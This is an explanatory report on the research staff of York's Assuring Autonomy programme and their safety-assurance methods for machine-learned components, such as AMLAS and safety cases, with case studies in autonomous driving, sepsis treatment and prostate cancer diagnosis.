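# The research staff of York's Assuring Autonomy programme and what they contributed

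## What was the Assuring Autonomy programme, and who did its research?

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) at the University of York, in England, researched the safety of robots, self-driving vehicles and other systems that act without a human operator. It began in January 2018. In April 2024 its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), took over the work with many of the same people. In engineering, assurance means producing justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as safety. York's researchers have mostly written methods for assuring systems in which some part learned its behaviour from data.

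Most of the money came from Lloyd's Register Foundation, an international charity. York's programme was a response to a review the Foundation published in October 2016, which identified gaps in the assurance and regulation of robotics and autonomous systems. In September 2018, Tim Kelly's *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme* described a five-year contract, with £10 million from the Foundation and about £2 million from York for management and leadership. The Foundation's page *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists the grant as £13.9 million over 2017 to 2028, a period that covers both the AAIP and the CfAA.

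York planned from the start to share the research with others. Kelly, then a professor on the programme team, told an audience that York had neither the resources nor the expertise to work alone. Alongside the research at York, the programme therefore paid outside teams to run "demonstrator" projects, in which they built or studied real autonomous systems. The first five covered assistive robots in healthcare, construction machines that work together, factory robots, medication management in a Derby intensive care unit, and road vehicles. There were eventually 25, in sectors including mining and space, according to Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*. The University of York's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme* page lists two further strands, training and free guidance for developers and regulators.

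Ana MacIntosh came to York in 2018 to set the programme up. In the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Staff Spotlight* (2025), she recalled that few people were thinking about the safety of autonomous systems at the time. Public discussion later turned to existential risk from AI, but the York group kept its focus on what MacIntosh called "more immediate, tangible and likely risks". The Centre for Assuring Autonomy announced its launch on 3 April 2024, and by May 2025 it had 11 academic staff, 15 postdoctoral researchers and 33 postgraduates.

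### Hazards, safety cases and argument patterns

A hazard is a state of a system that could lead to harm. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Richard Hawkins used the example of an insulin infusion pump, for which the manufacturer lists three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection from the device.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The pump's safety case starts from the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The engineer then defines each term in the claim. "Infusion pump" means the device in a particular design document. "Routine use" means use that follows the user's guide, for the conditions in the treatment guidelines. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as is reasonably practicable. The engineer next chooses a strategy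 for supporting the claim, in this case going through the hazards one at a time, which gives three smaller claims, one per hazard. The engineer keeps dividing claims until evidence, such as test results, can support each one directly. Hawkins took the procedure from Kelly, who had worked it out in a York doctoral thesis in 1999.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard way of drawing the resulting argument. The diagram starts with the top claim, with the definitions beside it as context, and runs down through the strategy and the smaller claims to the evidence. Replacing the details of the pump with blanks gives an argument pattern, in which "[system] is adequately safe for [use]" is supported by "the risk of [hazard] is adequately addressed", repeated for each hazard on the list. Much of York's guidance consists of such patterns and instructions for producing the documents that fill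 in the blanks.

Safety cases spread through British industry and beyond after disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. They have a mixed record. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the 2006 loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, found its safety case "riddled with errors" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, has argued that they encourage confirmation bias because their writers set out to support a conclusion they already hold.

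Hawkins accepts that these things happen but blames the way people write safety cases more than the notation. He proposes that writers challenge their own argument at every level of the diagram. In the pump example, they find a report of allergic reactions to the pump's materials, a hazard missing from the list. The original diagram looked complete, with a claim for every listed hazard, but it was wrong because it relied on an incomplete list.

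### Why learned software is hard to assure

With ordinary software, engineers can write down what an insulin pump should do at each blood sugar reading and check the program against it. If the pump had instead learned its dosing from patient records, nobody would have written the rule, and part of the specification would lie in the records. If those records included few children, the requirements documents wouldn't show the gap, so engineers would have to justify the data as well as the program.

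McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Safety of Autonomy* that training gives a computer experience of a task, so "the objectives are not directly defined". They consider this problem very important but secondary. The more fundamental problem, in their view, is that a machine now makes decisions without the understanding of the world that people acquire as they grow up. A person driving from York to London fills in countless details on the way, but the developers of a self-driving car have to give the machine those details. Autonomy is not new. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers for years and has a good safety record, but barriers keep people off its tracks and signals control its traffic, both to a greater degree than on a city street.

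### How the strands fit together

The same article is the best single overview of the York group's work. Its ten authors describe an autonomous system as a loop with four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. For example, an aircraft's barometer senses air pressure, and software derives altitude from it. The readings and derived facts form the system's model of the world, which it uses to make a decision. Its action then changes the world, and the loop starts again. The authors link five methods to this loop.

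| Method | What it covers | What the engineer has to show or find |
|---|---|---|
| SACE | The whole system | That the system is safe in its intended surroundings, and when it strays outside them |
| SAUS | Sensing and understanding | How errors in the world model could lead to hazardous decisions |
| SADA | Deciding and acting | Which decisions would be undesirable even with a perfect world model |
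| AMLAS | Each machine-learned component | That the component meets the safety requirements placed on it |
| SOCA | The system in society | That using the system is ethically acceptable |

Engineers use the methods to pass requirements down from the whole system to its components, and evidence back up. One requirement in the article is that a self-driving car should give way to emergency services. Engineers using SAUS would ask how the car might fail to recognise an ambulance, and with SADA they would ask whether it might recognise the ambulance but still choose a dangerous place to stop. They would then turn the answers into requirements on particular components. If a component is a trained neural network, its developers use AMLAS to build a safety case for it, which becomes part of the car's overall safety case. SOCA concerns what counts as acceptably safe.

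McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that this work was unfinished in 2024. They do not specify how much evidence a safety case needs, and they had more experience with AMLAS than with SACE. The three applications they highlight, in wildfire detection, emergency braking and healthcare, all use AMLAS. They propose a way to combine the five methods but report no trial of all five on one system.

### The researchers

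John McDermid directed the AAIP and now directs the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), with Ibrahim Habli as research director. Kelly's 2018 slides listed Hawkins, Colin Paterson and Chiara Picardi on the team beneath them. Hawkins had previously worked as a software safety engineer at BAE Systems and as a safety adviser in the nuclear sector. He was a senior research fellow in the AAIP, and in August 2026 the CfAA's *Our team* page listed him in its academic team.

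Paterson, now a senior lecturer in the same team, earned a doctorate in control theory in 1993. He then worked in software for much of the next two decades, becoming technical director of a consultancy unit at a large accountancy firm. In 2014 he returned to university for a second doctorate, in computer science at York. He researches systems that must act on uncertain information. According to the University of York, he is also training co-lead of SAINTS, its doctoral training centre for AI safety.

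Picardi's doctorate, also from York, is in electronic engineering. *Collaborating across disciplines to improve the safety assurance of autonomous systems*, an undated University of York profile from the AAIP years, describes her as a research associate who had been at the AAIP from the beginning. She co-wrote AMLAS and worked on DAISY, a project to build a robot that helps with the first assessment of patients in an emergency department. The CfAA did not list Picardi among its staff in August 2026, and her present post is unclear.

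Yan Jia and Mark Sujan brought knowledge of healthcare. The 2018 slides also list Jia, without the title of doctor. She has since completed a York doctorate in computer science, and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Staff Spotlight* (2025) introduced her in March 2025 as a lecturer in AI safety. She studies software that advises clinicians, for instance on treating sepsis or weaning patients off mechanical ventilation. Sujan, a professor, is a chartered specialist in human factors, the study of how people, tools and organisations work together. He has worked in safety-critical industries for more than 25 years. Both belong to the CfAA's academic team.

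Zoe Porter is a philosopher whose 2021 York thesis was on moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems (White Rose eTheses Online, *Items where Author is "Porter, Zoe"*). She was a research fellow when she wrote *Reflections on AI Governance in 2023* (Porter, 2023), and McDermid and colleagues still listed her in the AAIP in April 2024. In August 2025, Porter and colleagues gave her affiliation as York's Department of Computer Science alone, but gave Paterson's as both the department and the CfAA. She is not on the CfAA's 2026 staff list. The latest dated evidence therefore suggests that she is at York but outside the CfAA. An undated University of York page also lists her in the leadership team of SAINTS.

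Six other members of staff have clear research roles:

- Radu Calinescu, a professor of computer science, works on formal verification, the use of mathematics to check that a model of a system satisfies stated requirements. He led the AAIP's work on decision-making.
- Philippa Ryan studies through-life safety, or how to keep a system safe as it and its surroundings change. She spent years in industry as a safety assessor and consultant, and told the University of York that putting AI into safety-critical systems had run "counter to good industrial practice".
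- Victoria Hodge works on the safety of robots in uncertain environments.
- John Molloy, who came from the National Physical Laboratory in 2020, studies how surroundings affect the performance of sensors.
- Mark Nicholson works on data safety and developed York's master's module on the assurance of robots and autonomous systems.
- Simon Burton, formerly of DaimlerChrysler and Bosch, led the development of ISO PAS 8800, an international standard on AI safety in road vehicles.

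Research fellows such as Hodge and Molloy are York employees, but visiting and programme fellows mostly have careers elsewhere. The AAIP began to recruit these outside fellows from industry, universities and regulators in April 2019. Picardi described them as colleagues who joined a project for a set period and published with the staff. Farah Magrabi, whom Australia appointed as one of its representatives on the Global Partnership for AI in 2022, was an AAIP programme fellow. The CfAA's present fellows include Roger Rivett, previously Jaguar Land Rover's expert on functional safety, and Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Matt Osborne was a research fellow at York in 2024 and is now a visiting fellow. MacIntosh values the fellows as a guard against working in an echo chamber.

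### Who wrote what

Few of the group's publications have a single author. *INSYTE* has sixteen authors. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) has seven, including both directors, Paterson, Ryan, Jia and Sujan. Porter is not one of them, although the proposal includes the group's work on ethics. White Rose Research Online's *Items where authors include "Porter, Zoe"* listed 17 entries in January 2026. None is by Porter alone, and Habli or McDermid is a co-author of at least nine.

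The order of names is also little help in working out who did what. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid comes first and the other nine authors follow alphabetically. The narrower papers behind that article are a better guide. The article credits the method for perception to Molloy and McDermid, the analysis of decisions to Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, and the ethics argument to Porter, Habli, McDermid and Marten Kaas. It cites the AMLAS and SACE manuals under the university's name, without naming individuals. The infusion pump paper is unusual in having a single author, Hawkins.

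## How did Hawkins, Paterson and Picardi propose to show that a machine-learned component is safe?

Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson and Chiara Picardi's main proposal is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method that engineers follow while building a component. At each stage, they produce documents and test results that fill in part of a safety case. The component is the trained model and the hardware and software it runs on. Because some errors are more dangerous than others, its safety case doesn't rely on overall accuracy. For example, a car that reads a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is in more danger than one that reads it as 30 mph.

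### From a survey to a method

In a survey first posted in 2019, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson went through the life cycle of a learned model and listed the properties that each stage's output should have. Data, for instance, should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. In the same year Picardi, Hawkins, Paterson and Habli wrote an argument pattern for software that diagnoses retinal disease, with Picardi as first author.

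Picardi, Paterson and colleagues combined the two in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (2020). They marked the places on the safety-case diagram where an item, such as a data set, needs a separate argument that people can rely on it. Hawkins had proposed these marks in 2011 with Kelly and two others. The properties from the survey become the claims in each of these arguments. For a diagnostic tool meant for UK hospitals, for example, complete data might mean scans from all four models of MRI machine used there, and the evidence would be a check that the training set includes all four.

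That process had five stages and left much of deployment to future work. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) added an initial scoping stage and covered deployment in more detail in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) published a journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. The same six people wrote both, with the first two names swapped. The accepted manuscript of the journal version has no statement of who did what. The earlier papers link the list of properties to Paterson, the patterns to Picardi and the marks on the diagram to Hawkins, but each of the three worked with co-authors.

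### The six stages

| Stage | Claim the engineers have to support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements placed on it, in a defined environment | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model preserve the intent of those on the component | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough to develop and test the model | Checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
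| 4. Learning | The team developed the model in a suitable way | A log of design decisions, and the developers' own test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on inputs it has not met before | Independent tests, with mathematical proof where possible |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the real system | Tests on the final hardware, and arrangements for monitoring |

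At the end of each stage, the engineers fill in a pattern. The first pattern has blanks for the component's name and for the documents that describe the system and its environment. The engineers write in "the object detection component" and cite the reports, which gives them the top of the safety case. The claims from the later stages go below it. Results from one stage can also send the team back to an earlier one. If tests at stage five show that the component performs poorly in fog, for example, the team may have to rewrite a requirement from stage two and collect more data.

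### From a stop sign to a score

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. Its object detector draws a labelled box around each object in a camera image. The example is hypothetical, so its figures illustrate the reasoning and are not measurements of a real car.

The engineers begin with the vehicle. They ask how many stop signs it could miss per 1,000 miles and still match a careful and competent human driver. Dividing by the number of signs on a typical 1,000 miles of road gives an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so they then work out how many of those frames the detector has to get right. The car's top speed and its braking on a bad road determine how far away detection has to start. This leads to three requirements:

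- The detector finds a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.
- It reports a stop sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At stage two the engineers translate these into something they can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90. To calculate it, software compares each predicted box with the true one and divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. If the result is above a chosen cutoff, often 0.5, the detection counts as correct. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. When engineers lower the confidence score needed to report an object, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels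 of recall from 0 to 1, and mean average precision is the mean of these averages over the types of object.

A score of 0.90 doesn't guarantee that a detector meets the three requirements. Suppose a detector never gave a false alarm but found only 90% of stop signs. Its precision would be 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and would count as 0 after that, so it would score exactly 0.90 and pass. Yet it would miss 10% of the signs, twice what the first requirement allows. The score also depends on overlap between boxes in an image, while the position requirement is in metres on the road.

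Hawkins, Paterson and Picardi accept that engineers have to justify the threshold by showing that the model meets all three requirements. For position, they propose calculating distances from the images and showing that a box which fails on overlap also fails the 1.2-metre limit. But a safety argument requires the reverse, that every box more than 1.2 metres out fails on overlap. Otherwise, a detector could pass with signs in the wrong place.

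The 2021 guidance had already warned that relying too much on a single measure tends to produce systems that pass their tests but behave in unintended ways. In the worked example, though, the single score is best read as a first filter, because the team later returns to the separate requirements. It compares candidate models by their missed signs and false alarms at stage four, and checks all three requirements again at stage six.

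### Fog, rain and German roads

The score must also hold when conditions change, a property called robustness. The example lists six features: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign. Each has three or four levels, giving 1,728 combinations. At stage three, the engineers need images of every combination that could really occur.

The imagined data set falls short in several ways. The photographs come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. Some wildlife warnings are rare, so the team merges them into one class. There are too many speed limit signs, so it discards some. There are too few images of heavy rain, so it makes synthetic ones. The team records each of these decisions because it has to explain in the safety case why the repaired data are good enough.

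The engineers divide the data into three sets. Developers train the model on one and test candidate models on another. A separate team keeps the third from them until they have finished. This third set should contain many difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, and doesn't have to be balanced.

For fog, the example uses DeepCert, a tool that Paterson and five co-authors published in 2021. The engineers write a mathematical model of how fog alters an image, with a number for the fog's strength. DeepCert can prove that fog below a certain strength will not change the network's answer on any image in the verification set. In the article's illustrative graph, mean average precision falls below 0.90 once the fog strength passes 0.5. If the car will only meet thinner fog than that, the engineers can argue that the network is robust enough.

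This is stronger evidence than a few foggy photographs, but it covers only the images in the set and only fog that behaves like the model. Somebody still has to work out how many metres of visibility 0.5 corresponds to. DeepCert deals with labels, so the authors use another group's method to verify the position of the boxes. They add that proofs of this kind don't yet scale to many networks used in industry.

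At stage six, the team moves the model to the car's computer. In the example, this requires a lighter software library that stores the model's numbers less precisely, which may make the model less accurate. The team therefore repeats the verification tests on that computer.

### Two trials

Hawkins and Picardi applied every stage of AMLAS to a satellite system that detects wildfires. The ACTIONS demonstrator project's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* describes how a team followed AMLAS for two learned components, one on board the satellite that finds fires in images and sends alerts to emergency services, and one on the ground that maps burnt areas. In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) built their argument around two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one,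 and explained how the work at each stage controlled both. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme called this the first safety case for a machine-learned wildfire alert system. The case shows that people who know AMLAS well can complete the method, which is weaker evidence than a trial by outsiders would give.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, a Swedish group, provided that trial in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They built SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and published its code, data and full safety case. They believed it was the first complete use of AMLAS without its authors. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a person. A second network, the "safety cage", rejects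 images that don't resemble the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for objects such as traffic cones.

The team tested the component on 208,884 images kept out of training. Without the safety cage, the component gave false detections within 80 metres in 0.21% of images, against a limit of 0.1%. The cage reduced this to 0.015% but raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the limit of 7%.

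In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, the car always began to brake at the first possible moment. It avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and had barely slowed when it hit them.

Borg and colleagues criticise AMLAS only mildly. They describe it as high-level guidance whose details "must be chiseled out for each specific case", and they found that even this very simple setting produced a large safety case, with 34 kinds of document. Most of their other warnings concern their own set-up. The simulator contained only what somebody had put there, so the network saw very few kinds of object that weren't people. The team also struggled with the measures. For example, a box that covers only part of a pedestrian can count as a false detection, even though braking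 would be the right response.

Their published details show two further weaknesses. The team took the requirement of 93% accuracy from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked that it worked for SMIRK but didn't derive it from an acceptable level of risk, the step that links AMLAS to safety. They also checked the balance of ages and sexes across the whole data set, in which one figure in eight was a child, but not in the training data alone, which had just three figures, all adults. The network still found over 99% of children within 80 metres.

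The trial was also not fully independent. The team adapted many of its requirements from a 2020 paper that Hawkins and Picardi had co-written, and invited the developers of AMLAS to give a workshop.

### The system around the component

In both SMIRK collisions, the learned component met its requirements and the car still hit someone. AMLAS can't prevent this, because it starts from safety requirements that other engineers have already set. The safety case includes an explicit assumption that those engineers identified the requirements correctly.

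SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) is York's guidance for that earlier work. Hawkins was its first author in 2022, with Osborne, Parsons, Nicholson, McDermid and Habli. In the stop-sign example, engineers using SACE would decide how many missed signs are tolerable and what else in the car could catch a miss. If a digital map also recorded the signs, they could set a less strict requirement for the camera. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS has to be combined with SACE or an industry standard. Borg and colleagues used ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, and found that it fitted well with AMLAS.

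Both kinds of work continue after the system goes into use. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components*, from the University of Waterloo, points out that frost or dimmer light can make a component less reliable. Picardi and colleagues proposed in 2020 that engineers monitor the component's inputs, outputs, internal workings and surroundings. The 2025 article adds that a car should have a fallback, such as another component or a safer mode of driving, for when a monitor finds a problem. It also calls for slower reviews of whether the original requirements still make sense. Engineers on a prostate cancer project, for example, found new hazards once their tool was in use.

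It is still unclear how to build good monitors. Nobody labels the images while a car is driving, so the car can't count the signs it misses. Safety cages like SMIRK's look for unfamiliar inputs instead, but SMIRK's cage worked poorly at close range, and the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

Paterson and colleagues list monitoring among their open questions, along with how to set precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify the data on safety grounds. Hawkins and Shahbeigi surveyed work on requirements in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (2025) and warned that traditional approaches may not suit machine learning. AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before release. Others have applied it to a sepsis tool that used reinforcement learning, but the 2025 article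 lists that type of learning as needing further work. Large language models are not the article's main concern, and its worked example and patterns don't address them.

### Leveson's objection

Leveson's criticism that safety cases encourage confirmation bias applies directly to AMLAS. Every AMLAS pattern begins with a favourable claim, such as "ML safety requirement is satisfied", and engineers must then find support for it. Paterson and colleagues cite Leveson's 2011 paper on safety cases, but only among the references for the statement that safety cases had been identified as the best approach for software. They don't discuss her criticism.

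AMLAS partly addresses this by separating the people who verify the model from those who built it. The verifiers hold data that the developers have never seen, and gather it with an "adversarial mindset". Picardi and colleagues gave this job to an assurance team that looks for rare and difficult cases. This makes it harder for developers to overestimate how well a model performs.

The process gives less protection against a biased argument. In the 2020 version, completing the safety argument is one of the assurance activities, so the people looking for failures also help to make the case for safety. None of the 2025 version's eighteen activities is to build the opposing case. Outside reviewers can help. In the SMIRK project, a formal inspection of the requirements found two missing, including one that the system should recognise pedestrians of any size. Later tests showed that SMIRK was weak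 at detecting small, distant figures. It missed almost a quarter of the children beyond 80 metres, which was outside the range it was designed for. Hawkins later proposed that writers challenge their argument at every level, which would make this kind of criticism a regular part of writing a safety case.

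## What did Yan Jia and Mark Sujan add from medicine and human factors?

Yan Jia applied York's safety methods to software that advises doctors, and used the results to change how one such model was trained. Mark Sujan studied how such software changes clinicians' work and patients' care. Both start from the clinical work around the model, but they differ on how much it matters that a clinician makes the final decision.

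### Sudden changes of dose

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but nobody is sure of the best doses. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) adapted another group's model that recommends doses of both. The model uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that maximise its total reward. It learned from hospital records, gaining 15 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and losing 15 if not. It received smaller rewards along the way, based on organ function and lactate in the blood.

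Jia and colleagues began with the workflow on the ward, in which a doctor chooses the doses, sees the model's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant went through this workflow with a set of prompts. They asked what would happen if someone left out a step, or did it late, wrongly or when it wasn't wanted.

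They found six hazards for vasopressors alone. One was a sudden change between two consecutive doses. A sharp drop can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. The team listed 19 possible causes, including a kinked line and a nurse's miscalculation. Five were in the model's design or training.

The team then checked 2,160 patients whose records the model had not trained on. They counted a patient if the dose ever changed by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute in one step. Doctors had made such a change for 3% of the patients, and the model recommended one for 35%.

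Jia and colleagues made two main alterations. They gave the model a new input, the change from the patient's previous dose. They also changed what training minimises. The model estimates how much reward will follow from each of 25 combinations of doses, and training normally works to reduce the error in those estimates. The team added a penalty:

λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

Here V is the recommended vasopressor dose minus the previous one, and λ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero for changes of up to 0.75 and grows beyond that. The rewards for survival stayed the same. After retraining, the share of patients with a sudden change fell from 35% to 8%.

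The requirement was that sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice", and the team judged that the new model met it. But they had set no figure in advance, and 8% is still nearly three times the doctors' rate. The threshold is also generous. The model has five dose levels, with typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, so it is neither counted nor penalised. The paper also does not estimate how the new model would affect survival.

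Even so, in this study a hazard analysis led to a specific change in a model, and the result was measured. Much of the credit goes to Jia, who was first author of this paper and of an earlier conference version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020). Her doctoral thesis also has a chapter on safety-driven design.

### The AI Clinician

A second project dealt with the AI Clinician, another reinforcement learning system for sepsis, built by a group that included researchers at Imperial College London. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* describes Jia applying AMLAS to the system. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Clinical experts helped define four decisions that would probably give a patient too much or too little of a treatment. The team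 then used past records to count how often doctors had made these decisions and how often the AI would have recommended them.

| Unsafe decision | Times patients were at risk | How often doctors made it | AI's rate compared with doctors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Low blood pressure: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% | Lower |
| B. High blood pressure: maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% | Lower |
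| C. Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins: no fluid | 661 | 54% | No significant difference |
| D. Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid: maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37% | Lower |

Across all 984,269 decision points, doctors made these unsafe decisions 21,489 times (2.2%), and the AI recommended them 20,079 times (2.0%). The team then changed the reward, subtracting 30 points for each unsafe decision in the training records. The retrained AI recommended 18,929 unsafe decisions (1.9%), 12% fewer than the doctors made.

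Festor and colleagues concluded that making the AI safer reduced its performance only slightly. They estimated the value of the doctors' treatment decisions at 0, the original AI's at 99.5 and the retrained AI's at 90. These values are totals of expected reward, so they depend on how the team defined the reward, and the team expected the new penalties to lower the score. They counted unsafe decisions in the data the AI trained on, whereas Jia's earlier study used a separate test set.

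### What past records can show

Retrospective data let a team check, without risk to anyone, how often a model would make dangerous recommendations for patients like those in the records. They can't show what would have happened if doctors had followed the advice, because the records cover only how patients fared on the doses doctors actually gave. Festor and colleagues therefore did not assess whether the decisions they called safe led to better outcomes.

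Records also leave out the doctors' reasons. In scenario A, doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, perhaps because they had decided to tolerate it. The team tried to exclude patients whose treatment was being withdrawn, but expected that some remained. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure. If a definition labels more than half of doctors' decisions unsafe, some of those decisions are probably sound. The AI's lower rate could therefore be partly due to its missing exceptions that the doctors were right to make.

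Both sepsis studies used the same public database, MIMIC-III. Its records come from intensive care in Boston between 2001 and 2012, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. A British hospital would need to check both models on its own patients.

### Prostate biopsies in the NHS

Jia's next major safety case concerned Paige Prostate Suite, a product already in hospitals that analyses digital images of prostate biopsies. It labels each slide as suspicious or not and marks the single spot most likely to contain cancer. It also produces a tissue map that fades out the areas it classifies as harmless, and a second module grades the cancer. A study called ARTICULATE PRO introduced the software at three NHS trusts. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) analysed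 how the software was used, mainly at one trust.

They identified eight hazards:

- a slide with cancer that the software labels clear
- a clear slide that it labels suspicious
- a spot that falls on benign tissue
- a map that covers only part of the tumour
- a map that covers the tumour and benign tissue too
- a map that covers only benign tissue
- a grade that differs from the pathologist's
- a late result.

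In all but the first two and the last, the software has correctly labelled the slide as cancerous but got another part of the output wrong.

Jia and colleagues conclude that they found new hazards that nobody could have identified during development, but their comparison with the manufacturer's hazard log supports a narrower claim. The log already had a general entry for wrong measurement or grading of cancer, and the three map errors and the disagreement over grades are more precise versions of it. The added detail is still useful, because a pathologist can watch for a map that covers only part of a tumour more easily than for "false quantification".

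The clearest example of a risk created by deployment was that results could be assigned to the wrong patient. The hospital removed patients' identities before sending images to Paige, so its staff then had to match each result to the right patient. The hospital's IT specialists responded by creating a unique link for each patient's results.

Jia and colleagues also describe errors in three patients' results. In the first, the software flagged a benign slide as cancerous, although the patient had cancer in another sample. In the second, the spot fell on benign tissue and the map covered the tumour plus some benign areas. In the third, the software gave a Gleason score of 8 and the pathologist gave 7, where a higher score means more aggressive cancer. None of the three errors involved a map that missed part of a tumour.

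The team rated every hazard as a minor or moderate risk and decided that no further controls were needed. They based the ratings on judgement and experience because they couldn't yet calculate how often each error occurred. The hospital's evaluation had also not yet provided the evidence for the lowest-level claims in the safety case. One of the seven authors worked for Paige and another had done so at the time, while Jia and Habli declared no competing interests. Jia is the only author credited with both the original idea and the first draft.

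More evidence from the hospitals has since appeared. In July 2026, the University of Oxford announced the published results of ARTICULATE PRO in *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), describing them as evidence that laboratories can use AI safely and effectively in routine diagnosis. Clare Verrill, who led the study, also co-wrote the safety case.

### When does an explanation count as evidence?

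A model's advice is most valuable when it differs from what the clinician would have done, but that is also when it is hardest to judge. The simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* calls this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A doctor who receives unusual advice without context can't easily tell whether it is better than normal practice or harmful.

Jia uses explanations as safety evidence when they support a particular claim or help to control a particular hazard. In the sepsis study, she and her colleagues trained simpler models to imitate the recommendations, then shuffled the values of one input at a time to see which inputs mattered most. A standard score of organ failure ranked first for both the doctors and the model, and sex had little influence on either. The safety case uses this ranking as evidence that the model relies on sensible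 clinical factors, which should help doctors make an informed decision. In the prostate case, the spot and the map also serve as explanations because they show the pathologist where to check.

The main objection is that an explanation can mislead, either by making bad advice look reasonable or by making a clinician doubt a correct answer. Jia and colleagues report an example of such doubt from an earlier study of Paige's software. A pathologist had correctly called a slide cancerous. The software agreed, but the spot it marked was on benign tissue, and the pathologist changed the diagnosis to benign.

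That version of the software had no tissue map, which Jia and colleagues treat as an additional safeguard. Their second patient's results support this, since the map covered the tumour that the spot had missed. But the same model produces both the spot and the map, and three of the eight hazards are errors in the map. The team nonetheless rated the severity of a misplaced spot as negligible, based on experience so far, and said they would have to revise this rating if pathologists became less vigilant.

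The ranking in the sepsis study is weaker evidence, because the simpler models predicted only whether a patient would receive any vasopressor, not the dose. The ranking therefore can't show that the recommendations avoid sudden changes of dose, which was the hazard the safety case addressed. It also averages over many patients, whereas a doctor needs to know why the model recommends a dose for a particular patient. Explanations could provide good safety evidence, but somebody has to measure whether clinicians make better decisions with them.

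Jia has also written about explanations more generally. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* lists a paper by McDermid, Jia, Porter and Habli on the technical and ethical sides of explainability.

### Sujan and the whole clinical system

Sujan, then at Warwick Medical School and a consultancy, argued that safety is a property of the whole clinical system, so testing a model alone is not enough. He made this argument in *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence in patient care* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2019), which the AAIP funded. Two of its nine authors, Kath and Howard Grundy, were patients. They wrote the first draft, and Sujan wrote the later ones.

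The paper contains no new data. It argues that most studies compare a model with clinicians on one narrow task, although in practice the two will work together. Automation also changes what people do, so a clinician's performance without the software doesn't predict their performance with it.

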